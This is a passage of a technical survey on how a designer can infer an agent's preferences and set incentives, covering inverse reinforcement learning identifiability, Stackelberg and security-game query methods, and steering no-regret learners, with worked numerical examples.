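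An agent that sometimes chooses the worse option reveals more about how strongly it prefers the better one than an agent that never does. If the worker is noisily rational and considers only one day at a time, the odds of choosing home over the office are exp(λ(r_h − r_o)), where λ measures how reliably the worker picks the better option. A worker who chooses home on 73% of days must prefer it by 1/λ, which is 1 if λ is 1 and 10 if λ is 0.1. An observer who doesn't know λ therefore still can't set the bonus.

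Even if the observer knows λ, the behaviour of an agent that plans ahead still doesn't reveal a unique reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer can assign any values to the states and still find a reward function that produces exactly the observed behaviour. With n states and k actions, the observer has n × k unknown rewards but learns only n × (k − 1) independent numbers from behaviour, because the probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar established essentially the same limit for economists' models in 2002.

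The observer cannot separate what the agent gets now from what it expects later. Suppose a trainee with a discount factor of 0.7 takes a course that leads to a job. If the course is unpleasant (−1) and the job is worth 3, taking the course is worth −1 + 0.7 × 3 = 1.1. A trainee who values the course itself at 1.1 and the job at 0 would behave the same way. But if the employer stopped offering the job, only the second trainee would still take the course.

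This matters to a designer that changes the rules, but not to one that only adds payments, because an extra payment of 1 for the job makes the course worth 0.7 more to either trainee. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can determine the rewards, up to a constant, by seeing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. A designer may therefore have to vary the environment to learn the rewards.

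If money is already part of an agent's choices, watching can also reveal how much the agent cares. In the running example, suppose another firm once offered the agent 5 for the same task. If the agent accepted, its cost is 2, and if it refused, its cost is 6. An offer of 7 would have revealed nothing, because the agent would have accepted it in either case.

Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, where the tax on new cars had always been high and had varied little, so past data could not show directly how people would respond to a lower rate. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues inferred preferences from how Danes owned and traded cars, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Car owners give up known sums of money, so their choices help determine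 the scale of their preferences. Their forecasts still depend on the model of how car owners choose.

### Comparing cost, precision and risk

| Method | Cost | Precision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound query | The agent's or an expert's time | Can narrow an amount as far as the designer likes | A single wrong answer excludes the truth |
| Comparison | Low per question, but people tire after about ten | Amounts only if the options include money | Inconsistent answers when the options are close |
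| Rating | Similar to a comparison | Highest per answer, if accurate | More errors |
| Watching unpaid choices | Low if records exist, otherwise a long wait | Which option the agent prefers, but not by how much | A bonus that is far too small or far too large |
| Watching paid choices | The same | Limits on the amount | The agent never faced a revealing price |

The agent also has a reason to lie when it knows its answer will set its bonus. An agent with a cost of 2 gains 4 if it can convince the designer its cost is 6. Past behaviour is less likely to be distorted in this way, provided the agent did not know a future employer would study it.

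A designer can combine more than one kind of data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that different kinds can each remove some of the ambiguity that the others leave. If the employer has seen that a worker always stays at home, it can learn something about how strong that preference is by asking whether they would come in for 20 a day.

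Searching records first is often best. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records show how the agent in the running example responded to an offer between 2 and 6. Searching them is then worth half the value of perfect information, or 0.8. The former employer's answer is also worth 0.8, and costs 0.5. If the designer can fall back on that answer, the search is worth only 0.65, because it would sometimes replace an answer the designer could have bought. The designer should therefore search first if that costs less than 0.65, and pay the former employer only if the records reveal nothing.

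## Trying incentives and observing the response

If the records reveal nothing and the former employer charges too much, the designer can still learn about the agent's preferences by making it an offer and observing the response. The designer has to offer something anyway, so it can choose a first offer that will also be informative. This works best with a myopic agent, since one that looks ahead might refuse an offer it would otherwise accept, in the hope of a better one.

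Suppose the designer in the running example needs the same agent to do N tasks, one after another, and can change the bonus each time. It starts by offering 2. If the agent accepts, its cost is 2 and the designer earns 8 on every task. If the agent refuses, its cost is 6, so the designer loses the first task, raises the bonus to 6 and earns 4 on each of the others. Its expected total is:

0.6 × 8N + 0.4 × 4(N − 1) = 6.4N − 1.6

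| Number of tasks | Start at 2, move to 6 if refused | Always offer 2 | Always offer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 8 |
| 10 | 62.4 | 48 | 40 |

With one task, the trial is the same as the best guess. Each further task increases the trial's advantage over the best guess by 1.6, because the designer no longer repeats an offer that the agent has refused.

Both kinds of agent accept the safe bonus of 6, so offering it doesn't reveal which kind the agent is. Starting at 2 instead gains 4N if the cost is low and loses 4 if it is high. The trial is therefore better than the safe offer whenever the probability of a low cost is above 1/(N + 1). That threshold is one half with one task and one tenth with nine.

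A refusal may do more harm than the loss of one task. With ten tasks, the trial earns 22.4 more than the safe offer on average, and the agent refuses 40% of the time. If each refusal caused more than 56 in additional damage, the designer should offer 6 from the start. The guard who could lose 1,000 by testing which target an attacker prefers is in this position.

If the agent's cost could be anything from 2 to 6, the designer also has to decide how much risk of refusal to accept when testing offers. It could offer 4 and keep halving the range, or start at 5.5 and lower the offer by 0.5 at a time until the agent refuses. Suppose there are six tasks and the designer needs to know the cost only to within 0.5. If the cost is 3.2, halving loses a total of 8.8 compared with knowing the cost from the start, while stepping down loses 13.3, mostly because the designer overpays for longer. If the cost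 is 5.7, halving loses 13.8 because the agent refuses three times in a row, while stepping down loses 5.8.

### Guessing an objective and testing the guess

An agent that makes a sequence of choices has a reward for every state, so the designer can't simply raise one number until the agent agrees. The method that Zhang and Parkes call active indirect elicitation handles this by testing one complete guess at a time:

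1. Write down what the agent's behaviour so far implies about its rewards.
2. Guess a set of rewards that fits all of this, and under which some affordable incentive would lead to better behaviour than any seen so far.
3. Offer the incentive that would be best if the guess were right.
4. Observe what the agent does.
5. Rule out all rewards under which the agent would have done something else.
6. If this is the best behaviour so far, record the incentive that produced it. Go back to step 2, and stop if no guess qualifies.

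In a simplified version of the walk home, home is one step from the park. The child gets r_p per step in the park and r_h once when he gets home, and his parents offer him a treat worth b for getting there. With a discount factor of 0.7, staying in the park is worth r_p/0.3 and leaving is worth r_p + 0.7 × (r_h + b). He leaves if b is more than r_p/0.3 − r_h.

His parents first guess that the park is worth 1 and home 1.5. If so, he would need a treat of just over 1.83 to come home, so they offer 1.9. He stays in the park. This rules out their guess and every other pair of values that would need a treat below 1.9, such as 0.9 for the park and 1.2 for home. They next guess 1.3 for the park and 1.5 for home, which would need a treat of just over 2.83, so they offer 2.9. This time he comes home.

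The parents still don't know what either place is worth to him. He might value the park at 1.2 and home at 1.3, or the park at 1.1 and home at 1.4. They know only that the smallest treat that would get him home is between 1.9 and 2.9, so a treat of 2.9 is enough. Zhang and Parkes assume a designer who has a limit on what it can offer but doesn't otherwise mind how much it spends. They show that their approach can also handle a designer who wants to save money. Parents who wanted to do so would go on to test smaller treats.

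The general rule for step 5 is the condition from Ng and Russell, with the incentive added to the unknown rewards. If the designer offers an incentive Δ, which lists a payment for each state, and the agent responds with policy π′, then for every action a:

(P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ 0

Because the designer knows the size of the payments in Δ, the agent's responses now also reveal the scale of its rewards.

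Each response gives one inequality for every combination of a state and an alternative action, while an answer to a direct question usually gives only one inequality. With 16 states and five actions, each round gives 64 inequalities, though many may be redundant.

The designer also needs a way to choose among the guesses that still qualify. Zhang and Parkes's best rule, which they call two-sided slack maximisation, looks for a guess far from the edges of the remaining possibilities, then for an incentive that would work by the widest possible margin if that guess were right. Ruling out a guess near the edge may eliminate very little else. Similarly, if an incentive that should only just work fails, the failure contradicts only a few guesses close to the one the designer made.

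### The walking-home experiment

Zhang and Parkes tested the method on simulated children in grids of up to 16 squares. A child could walk in four directions or stay put. They set the limit on incentives so that parents could usually get the child to come home after a stop at the park, but rarely get him to skip the park. They ran ten random instances for each setting and stopped any run that had not finished after 50 rounds.

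With two-sided slack maximisation, the method took fewer than seven rounds on average at every grid size, including the rounds needed to establish that no better incentive existed. A rule based only on which outcome was most attractive for the parents did badly in small grids, because its early offers ruled out little. In the larger grids, all four rules tested averaged fewer than 15 rounds.

Computing time grew much faster than the number of rounds. On a desktop computer from that period, finding the best incentive took about 20 seconds for 16 states and four to seven minutes for 20. With 20 states and five actions, the agent has 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. A faster computer would shorten these times, but they appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states.

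The problem is hard even if the designer knows the agent's rewards. Zhang and Parkes proved this by showing that the knapsack problem, in which someone has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit, is a special case of it. Similarly, a teacher with a limited supply of gold stars has to find the most valuable combination of good habits to encourage, given how much the teacher values each habit and how many stars it requires.

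The number of rounds is encouraging, but the simulated children met the method's assumptions perfectly. They planned optimally, never changed their preferences and ignored the effect of their behaviour on later treats. The simulated parents also saw what the child would do even in squares he never visited, whereas real parents see only the route he takes. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extended the approach to designers who observe only part of the agent's behaviour.

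The assumption of perfect planning matters because the method rules out possibilities permanently. If the child stays in the park one afternoon because he has met a friend, his parents may rule out his true preferences. They could guard against this by repeating an offer before drawing conclusions from it, but this would take more rounds.

### Aiming for one chosen behaviour

The designer's task is easier when it wants one particular policy, such as taking the shortest way home, than when it wants the best policy its incentives can bring about. If the designer knows the agent's rewards, it can find the smallest incentive that works with a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even for large problems. If it doesn't know them, it can use the same loop of guessing and testing, and Zhang and Parkes proved that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

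The proof depends on the designer guessing the centre of gravity of the region formed by the rewards that still qualify. This region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the incentive fails, the agent's response rules out everything on one side of a flat cut, including the guess. By a theorem Branko Grünbaum published in 1960, any such cut removes at least 1/e of the region's volume, or about 37%.

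Suppose there are 16 states, each with a reward between 0 and 4, and the designer uses the discount factor and safety margin from the walking-home experiment. Dividing the space of possible rewards into cubes small enough for one failed test to rule out a whole cube gives about 10⁵² cubes. Testing them one by one would be infeasible, but 263 rounds are enough if each round removes 37% of the remaining possibilities.

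This guarantee doesn't hold when the designer would accept any of several policies. The rewards that qualify under each policy form a convex region, but the union of these regions may not be convex, so the designer can't rely on a single cut to remove a fixed share.

Finding the exact centre of gravity is very hard, so the designer would have to approximate it by averaging random points from the region. Even the approximation takes a number of steps that grows with the sixth power of the number of states. In practice, Zhang and Parkes again preferred to maximise slack. In a simulation where an advertiser paid a website's owner to rearrange its links, maximising slack took about ten rounds on average with up to 100 states.

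### Finding where the agent's response changes

A designer that influences an agent through its own strategy, as a guard does, can learn in a similar way. It commits to one mixture of actions after another and observes the agent's response to each. Researchers call each trial a query and try to keep the number of queries low.

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, includes a game that shows what the designer is looking for. The designer can play U, M or D, and the agent can respond with L, C or R. The agent earns 1 if it plays L against U, C against M or R against D, and nothing otherwise, so it responds to whichever action the designer plays most often. The designer earns 4 when it plays M and the agent plays L, and at most 1 otherwise. It therefore wants to play M as often as possible while the agent still plays L. Its best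 commitment is to play U half the time and M half the time, which earns it 2 on average if the agent breaks the tie by playing L.

All mixtures of the designer's actions that lead to the same response from the agent form a response region. This game has three regions, which meet where the designer plays each action a third of the time. If the designer doesn't know the agent's payoffs, it has to find the borders between regions by experiment.

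Letchford and colleagues published a method for this in 2009. The designer tries random mixtures until it has seen each response at least once. Suppose the agent plays L against 60% U, 30% M and 10% D, and C against 20% U, 70% M and 10% D. Between these mixtures there must be a border where the agent's response changes. The designer tries the midpoint, with 40% U and 50% M, and the agent plays C. It then tries 50% U and 40% M, and the agent plays L. Halving the remaining gap repeatedly leads the designer to the border, at 45% U and 45% M.

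The border is a straight line, so finding one more point in the same way is enough to determine all of it. With more actions, the border is a flat surface and the designer needs more points. Once the designer knows all the borders, it can calculate the best mixture in each region and choose the best overall.

If the designer has m actions and the agent has n, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to:

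n log n / V + m × n² × L

V is the smallest region's share of all mixtures, and L is the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs exactly. The first term accounts for finding every response by chance, and the second for locating the borders.

However, V may be tiny. If the agent responds in a certain way only when an employer checks between 50% and 50.1% of its work, the employer would need to try about 1,000 random check rates to find this response. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) points out that 1/V can grow exponentially with L even if the designer has only two actions. Letchford and colleagues had argued that a designer can ignore very small regions because solutions in them are too unstable. That is reasonable for an employer who can't control its check rate to a tenth of a percentage point, but less reasonable for a computer that can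 set the rate that precisely.

The designer needs far fewer queries if it has a complete list of the agent's possible objectives. Letchford and colleagues showed that the designer can try the best strategy for each objective in turn and keep whichever earned the most. One of these strategies must be the best for the actual agent, so the designer never needs more queries than there are objectives. In the running example, the designer has two objectives to consider and needs only one trial.

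### Responses that hide in corners

Peng and colleagues replaced the random search with a systematic one. The designer locates the borders between the responses it has seen, then tests the corners of each resulting area. Response regions are convex, so if the agent gives the same response at every corner, it gives that response everywhere inside the area. If a corner produces a new response, the designer has found another region and continues from there.

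This removes the exponential dependence on L, but an area can have very many corners. The number of queries stays manageable if either the designer or the agent has only a few actions. If both have many, the number of queries may grow exponentially, and Peng and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in the worst case.

Their proof uses a game in which one of the agent's responses is worth a great deal to the designer. The agent gives this response only if the designer divides its time almost equally among one particular half of its actions. The agent's other responses give no hint about which half, so the designer has to try every possible half. The number of possible halves grows from 252 with ten actions to 184,756 with 20.

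*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, by Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), found gaps in the method. At a corner, several responses are equally good for the agent, and Peng and colleagues had assumed that the agent would choose whichever one the method needed. The random mixtures could also land so close to a border that locating it took an exponential number of halvings. The corrected method tests points slightly inside each corner and picks its random mixtures from a grid of limited precision. It doesn't need the earlier assumptions, and the number of queries is still manageable if either side has few actions. But one term in the new limit on queries grows with the seventh power of the number of actions the designer has, so the result mainly shows what is possible in principle, and the method may take more queries than a designer can make in practice.

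Security games are easier, because protecting a target changes only what the attacker can gain from that target. Blum and colleagues used this in 2014. Their defender protects only targets that have already been attacked. If the attacker ignores an unprotected target even as the defender strengthens protection elsewhere, the defender has no reason to protect it. If the attacker strikes it, the defender discovers a new attacker response without searching at random.

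Blum and colleagues' defender also doesn't have to map the borders. For each target, it looks for the best patrol that still leads to an attack there, and it only needs to know whether the attacker chose that target. It walks randomly through such patrols and gradually concentrates on the better ones. For n targets, the number of queries grows roughly as n^6.5 × L. Peng and colleagues later reduced this to n³ × L by showing that testing a single well-chosen patrol can replace testing all the corners of a region.

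With eight targets, n^6.5 is about 740,000 and n³ is 512. The formulas leave out constant factors and L, so the actual number of queries could be different. Every query in a security game is an attack, and a defender who saw one a week would need almost ten years to see 512. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such observations are rare and valuable in real life. These methods are better suited to settings where responses are frequent and a bad one does little harm, such as setting prices on a website.

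A noisily rational agent may be easier to learn about than a perfectly rational one, because its mistakes show how strongly it prefers one response to another. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) found that if the designer can see how often the agent chooses each response, it can recover the agent's payoffs from as many commitments as the designer has actions, regardless of how many responses the agent has. If the designer sees only one response at a time, it has to repeat its commitments, but the total number of commitments still doesn't grow exponentially.

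### A different agent every round

All these methods assume that the designer faces the same agent each time, or a series of agents with the same objective. Suppose instead that the designer in the running example meets a new agent for every task, and each one independently has a 60% chance of a low cost. If one agent refuses a bonus of 2, the designer learns nothing about the next agent's cost. It can learn only how common each cost is. Even if it knows this exactly, its best option is to offer everyone 2 and earn 4.8 per task, instead of the 6.4 it would approach with a single agent.

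Learning from a changing population is much harder if the designer doesn't know which objectives its members might have. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a designer that sees only the agents' actions may accumulate regret in proportion to 2^(2L), where L is again the number of binary digits in the payoffs. That factor is about 1,000 for five digits and about 18 billion billion for 32, a common size for numbers in computers. This can happen even if the designer and the agents have only a handful of actions.

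The reason is similar to the problem of the hidden half. In the games that Bollini and colleagues construct, the designer earns something only if its commitment falls in one tiny region. All commitments outside that region produce identical observations, so the designer can't tell where to search. As with Letchford and colleagues' small regions, a designer that can't control its commitments precisely enough to hit the region would lose little by ignoring it.

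The designer's prospects improve if it learns each agent's type after the agent has acted, as when the police identify an attacker's group. It then knows which earlier responses came from agents with the same objective. In each stage of Bollini and colleagues' method, the designer estimates how common the types are, sets aside the rarest ones, and maps the response regions of the others. It then discards commitments that are clearly too poor and repeats the process with half the tolerance.

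With this method, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds if the size of the game stays fixed. Over 100 times as many rounds, total regret is about ten times as large, so the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The designer no longer has to explore without regard to regret, because it stops using commitments once it knows they are bad.

### Alternating between testing and using what it knows

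A designer that has to earn something while it learns must decide in every round whether to test the agent further or act on its current estimate. With a prior and a small number of rounds, it can work through a decision tree, as in the running example. For larger games the tree is too big to work through in full, and Blum and colleagues describe a method by Marecki and others that explores only part of it. The method simulates many random continuations of the game, records how well each first move turned out, and simulates moves more often if they look promising or have rarely been tried.

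Two papers from 2026 use a simpler rule for agents that choose an amount rather than one of a few actions. In the earlier one, *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang), a planner wants each agent to choose a certain amount and influences that choice with a payment or charge per unit. One application is electricity pricing, where the planner doesn't know how much each household minds changing its consumption.

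Suppose a household can move up to 10 units of its daily consumption to the night, and the inconvenience of moving x units is 0.25x². The last unit moved adds about 0.5x to the inconvenience. If the planner pays 3 per unit, the household keeps moving units until one more would add 3, so it moves 6. The planner can infer that the inconvenience of one more unit is exactly 3 at that point. If the planner pays 5 or more, the household moves all 10 units, so payments of 5 and 8 get the same response.

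Vasileiou and colleagues use the term "informative region" for the payments that lead to a choice strictly between the two limits. In this example, these are the payments above 0 and below 5. The planner doesn't know the region in advance, because it depends on the household's preferences, but the planner can recognise an informative payment from the response. If the household moves 6 units, the payment was informative. If it moves 0 or 10, the planner leaves that observation out of its estimate.

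In the running example, the agent can only do the task or refuse, so every response is at a limit. An agent with a continuous choice reveals much more. Suppose the planner knows that the household's inconvenience has the form a × x². If there is no measurement error, one informative payment is enough to find a. The planner can then calculate that paying 3.5 per unit will get the household to move 7 units. A formula with three unknown numbers would take three different informative payments.

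The planner's data contain errors, so the planner has to keep testing payments. It can't rely on its current best payment for this, because repeating nearly the same payment gives information about only one part of the household's cost curve. Vasileiou and colleagues' algorithm therefore measures how much information the data contain about the least certain part of the estimate. If this measure falls below a threshold, the planner issues a random payment and updates its estimate. Otherwise, it uses the payment that would be right if the estimate were correct. The threshold rises over time, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the share of rounds spent on tests shrinks.

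Regret here is the squared distance between what the agents do and what the planner wants, summed over rounds. After t rounds, it is at most proportional to t^(2/3) × log t, so the average per round approaches zero, but slowly. Going from 1,000 rounds to 1,000,000 lowers the upper bound on average regret by a factor of only five.

In simulations with three agents and 100 runs, the estimates and the average regret improved at about the predicted rates. But when the random payments varied too little, information built up so slowly that average regret hardly fell during the simulated period. The theory describes long-run behavior, so a planner with a fixed number of rounds can't use it to decide how much to vary the payments.

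The later paper, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), allows the agents to affect one another, as drivers do when they choose between congested roads. It measures regret by squared losses in social cost, and its upper limit on total regret after t rounds is proportional to t^(1/2) × log t. Going from 1,000 rounds to 1,000,000 therefore lowers the limit on average regret per round by a factor of about 16.

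Vasileiou and colleagues also deal with disturbances that change the agents' behaviour itself. On a hot day, for example, a household may move less of its consumption than usual. The weather then affects both the response and the error in the planner's equation, so the usual method of fitting a curve gives a biased estimate, however much data the planner collects. To correct this, the planner makes each test payment three times. The disturbances on the three occasions are independent, so the planner can combine two of the responses in a way that cancels the bias, and use the third to check that the payment is safely inside the informative region. The long-run rates stay the same, provided the disturbances are small compared with the range of amounts the agents can choose.

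Both papers assume that agents immediately settle on their best response to each new payment. If a household needs several weeks to adjust, a planner that observes its response too soon would be misled.

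## When the agent is itself still learning

Some agents are still learning what suits them, such as a household that takes weeks to adjust to a new electricity price, a new employee who doesn't yet know how tiring a task is, or a bidding program that changes its bids after every auction. At the start, these agents may know no more about their own objectives than the designer does, and they improve by trial and error.

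Theorists usually assume only that the agent is a no-regret learner, which in the long run does about as well as its best single action. Its regret over T rounds is:

R(T) = max over a of [ Σ v(a, d_t) ] − Σ v(a_t, d_t)

Here d_t is the designer's choice in round t, a_t is the agent's action and v is the agent's payoff. The average, R(T)/T, approaches zero as T grows, whatever the designer does. Under many standard methods, R(T) grows like √T. If R(T) = √T, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

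This limits how much the agent's mistakes can cost it in total, but not when it makes them.

### Why raising and lowering a payment fails

Suppose the agent's cost in the running example could be anything from 2 to 6. If the agent were myopic, the designer could find the cost by lowering the bonus after each acceptance and raising it after each refusal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that this fails with a learner because earlier payments still affect what the agent does now.

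Suppose an agent whose cost of doing a task is 3 per round keeps a running total of what the task would have earned it so far, after that cost, and does the task whenever the total is positive. Many standard no-regret methods are smoothed versions of this rule. If the designer offers 6 for ten rounds, the total reaches 30. If the designer then offers 2, the total falls by only 1 per round, so the agent keeps working at a loss for 30 rounds, and the designer concludes that its cost is at most 2. If the designer had instead offered 2 for the first 30 rounds and then 4, the agent would have refused for another 30 rounds, and the designer would have concluded that its cost was above 4.

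Waiting longer doesn't always help, because a learner's regret can be negative. Suppose the designer offers 5 for 50 rounds and then 1 for 50 rounds, and the agent does the task only in the first half. It earns 100. Always doing the task would have earned it 0, as would never doing it, so its regret is −100. The agent could then refuse a bonus of 5 for another 50 rounds, giving up 2 each time, which would only bring its regret up to 0. A designer that keeps raising and lowering its offers helps the agent build up negative regret.

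A single test works. If the designer offers 4 in every round, this agent forgoes 1 each time it refuses, so the limit on its regret also limits how many times it can refuse. One such test is enough when the only possible costs are 2 and 6, but problems arise when the designer needs a second test.

### Steering a learner whose payoffs are known

A designer that already knows the agent's payoffs can pick one strategy and keep to it, without testing anything. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that this brings the designer arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round in the long run, against any no-regret learner. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some alternative always matches or beats.

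The designer has to make the response it wants strictly best for the agent. In the earlier example, the employer gets 10 from careful work and pays 4 for each check, while the worker loses 1 by taking care and 2 if a check finds careless work. Checking half the time would bring the employer 8 per round if the worker took care, but it leaves the worker indifferent, so a learner could cut corners forever without regret. If the employer checks 60% of the time, the worker loses 0.2 more per round by cutting corners than by taking care. A worker whose regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100 can then cut corners at most 500 times. Per round, the employer gives up 0.4 for the extra checks and an average of at most 0.5 for careless work, so it averages at least 7.1.

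With a 55% check rate, it could be sure of only 6.8, because the worker could cut corners 1,000 times. A worker who is still learning therefore requires a wider margin than one who responds optimally at once.

The margin can shrink as the game gets longer. Over a million rounds with a regret of at most 1,000, the employer could check about 53.5% of the time and lose less than 0.3 per round. Average regret is a tenth of what it was in the shorter game, and the employer's loss is about a third. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) found the same square-root relationship between average regret and loss for a wide class of problems, and showed that in some cases no strategy can improve on it. The designer needs to know a limit on the agent's regret, but not how the agent learns.

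A designer could also try to exploit the agent's slow reactions. If it paid the agent with a cost of 3 a bonus of 6 for ten rounds and then nothing, the agent would do ten more tasks for free. The designer would still have paid 60 for 20 tasks, or 3 each, which equals the agent's cost. Deng and colleagues proved that such schemes never beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting amount if the learner has only two actions, but sometimes do if it has three or more and follows past totals. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that no fast method can find a nearly optimal scheme for every game unless P = NP, even if the designer knows all the payoffs and the agent's exact learning rule.

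### Two games the designer cannot tell apart

A designer that doesn't know the agent's payoffs may be unable to achieve even the Stackelberg value. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved this in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* with two small games. In each game, the designer plays top or bottom and the agent plays left or right. The designer has the same payoffs in both games and doesn't know which one it is playing.

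| Designer plays | Agent goes | Designer's payoff | Agent's payoff in game 1 | Agent's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top | Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, the agent always prefers right, so the designer should always play bottom and gets 0.1. In game 2, the agent prefers left against top and right against bottom. The designer should play top half the time and bottom half the time, which leaves the agent indifferent. If the agent then chooses left, the designer gets 0.5.

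Suppose the agent always goes right. To do well in game 1, the designer has to play bottom in all but a vanishing share of the rounds. The designer sees the same behaviour in game 2, so it plays bottom just as often there. Right is the agent's best response to bottom in game 2 as well, so the agent has almost no regret. But the designer gets 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, however long the game lasts.

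Playing top for a while to see how the agent responds may not help. In game 2, the agent has no regret about always going right until the designer has played top in more than half of all rounds so far. After 900 rounds of bottom, that takes more than 900 rounds of top. The agent can't go right forever against a designer that keeps playing top, so Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar have it switch to a standard learning method once the designer has deviated too much from bottom. They set the limit so high that a designer that does well in game 1 will rarely reach it.

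For every designer strategy, then, some no-regret learner causes a constant loss per round in one of the two games. Whatever vanishing share of the rounds the designer sets aside for tests, some learner can outlast the tests.

A designer that knew the payoffs would have no difficulty with either game. In game 2, it would commit to playing top 51% of the time. The agent would then get 0.02 less per round from going right than from going left, so in the long run it would nearly always go left, and the designer would get about 0.49. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar conclude that the difficulty is in learning the payoffs, not in steering the agent.

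The theorem is less discouraging for a designer that has some idea of the learner's patience and can accept a tiny permanent loss. Suppose there are a million rounds and the agent's regret never exceeds 1,000. The designer plays top 60% of the time for the first 10,000 rounds. In game 2, the agent earns 0.2 less per round by going right than by going left, so it goes right at most 5,000 times. In game 1, it earns 0.46 less by going left, so it goes left at most about 2,200 times. The designer can therefore tell the games apart by counting the agent's moves. In game 1, the designer loses at most 600 from the test, spread over a million rounds.

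Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) obtained a more general result of this kind in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* They assume that the agent's regret is small relative to the time elapsed at every stage, not just at the end. The designer can then learn a nearly optimal strategy by playing each test strategy until it outweighs all earlier play, provided that none of the agent's response regions is extremely small. This can take a very long time. If the first test takes ten rounds and each test must be ten times as long as the last, six tests take more than a million rounds.

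The number of rounds the designer needs grows only polynomially with the number of tests when the agent is a forgetful learner, whose regret is small over any long stretch of rounds. But Brown and colleagues also constructed games in which the designer needs exponentially many rounds against a learner that favors the actions with the highest total past payoff. In these games, the agent has safe actions that do fairly well against several of the designer's actions but bring the designer nothing. The agent gives them up only when a single designer action makes up most of the history of play.

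### Estimating first, then leaving a margin

A designer can do much better if it knows something about how the agent learns. In Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar's approach, the designer spends a vanishing share of the rounds estimating the agent's payoffs, then commits to one strategy for the rest of the game. It picks a strategy that makes the response it wants the best one for the agent, even if the estimate is slightly wrong.

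The estimate needn't be exact. If the agent's regret over T rounds grows like √T and the estimate is accurate enough, the designer's average loss falls like 1/T^(1/4), so 10,000 times as many rounds reduce it to a tenth. Lin and Chen found the same rate for known payoffs.

The designer also doesn't need to know the scale of the agent's payoffs, because the designer is choosing its own strategy, not the size of a payment.

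Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give two examples of update rules that reveal enough. In the first, the agent has two actions and always shifts towards whichever would have been better against the designer's last strategy. Suppose a worker takes care 40% of the time. If that rate rises after the employer checks 60% of the time, taking care must be the better response to a 60% check rate, even if the worker is still careless more than half the time. The employer can use the direction of each change to search for the check rate at which the worker is indifferent between the two actions, and seven halvings locate it to within one percentage point. Whether a similar method works for agents with more than two actions is an open question.

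The second example covers a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights, in which the agent multiplies the odds of an action by an exponential of its payoff advantage. If the multiplier for going left is exp(0.1 × the advantage of left) and the odds rise from 1 to 1.105, left was better by 1. The designer plays each of its own actions many times to average out any noise in the agent's updates, then calculates the payoff differences.

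These assumptions are plausible for software whose method the designer knows, but much less so for an employee. The designer might instead rely on a prediction from a machine learning model. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accurate simulator of the learner can reduce the number of rounds needed from exponential to polynomial, even counting the rounds the designer spends practicing against the simulator.

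A prediction of unknown quality is harder to use. When each side has only two actions, the designer can test the prediction in relatively few rounds. If a model predicts that a worker is indifferent at a 50% check rate, the employer can try 48% and 52% for long enough to see whether the worker's response changes. But Handina and colleagues proved that in larger games no method can always guarantee the designer both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and no regret when it is bad. In some games, confirming a prediction takes about as many rounds as learning the best strategy without one. In their simulation of rangers and elephant poachers, however, the rangers gained from a correct prediction of the poachers' payoffs and fell back on a safer strategy when the prediction was wrong.

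### Letting payments mirror the agent's preferences

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a way to learn an agent's preferences without knowing how it learns. The designer pays for every action, including refusal, and tries to minimize the agent's total reward. The payments across actions must add up to a fixed total, because otherwise the designer would pay nothing.

In the running example, suppose the payments for doing the task and refusing always add up to 6. If the agent's cost is 3, payments of 4.5 for doing the task and 1.5 for refusing leave it with 1.5 either way. Under any other split, the agent could get more than 1.5 by choosing one of the actions. The designer therefore does best with the split that makes the agent indifferent, where the difference between the two payments equals the agent's cost.

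The designer doesn't know this split, but it can approach it without knowing the agent's cost. After each round, it moves a little of the payment from the action the agent took to the other action.

The agent may react slowly, so the payments can swing too far in either direction, but their averages still settle at the right values. They can't average 5 and 1, for example. If they did, always doing the task would have left the agent with 2 per round, so a no-regret learner must have earned nearly 2. But the designer's rule is also a no-regret method, and fixed payments of 4.5 and 1.5 would have held the agent to 1.5 per round, so the agent can't have earned much more than 1.5.

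In general, let v(a) be the agent's utility from action a, p̄(a) the average payment for it, and w the reward that the agent gets from every action under the equalising payments. If R is the agent's regret over T rounds and D is the designer's, then for every action:

v(a) + p̄(a) ≤ w + (R + D)/T

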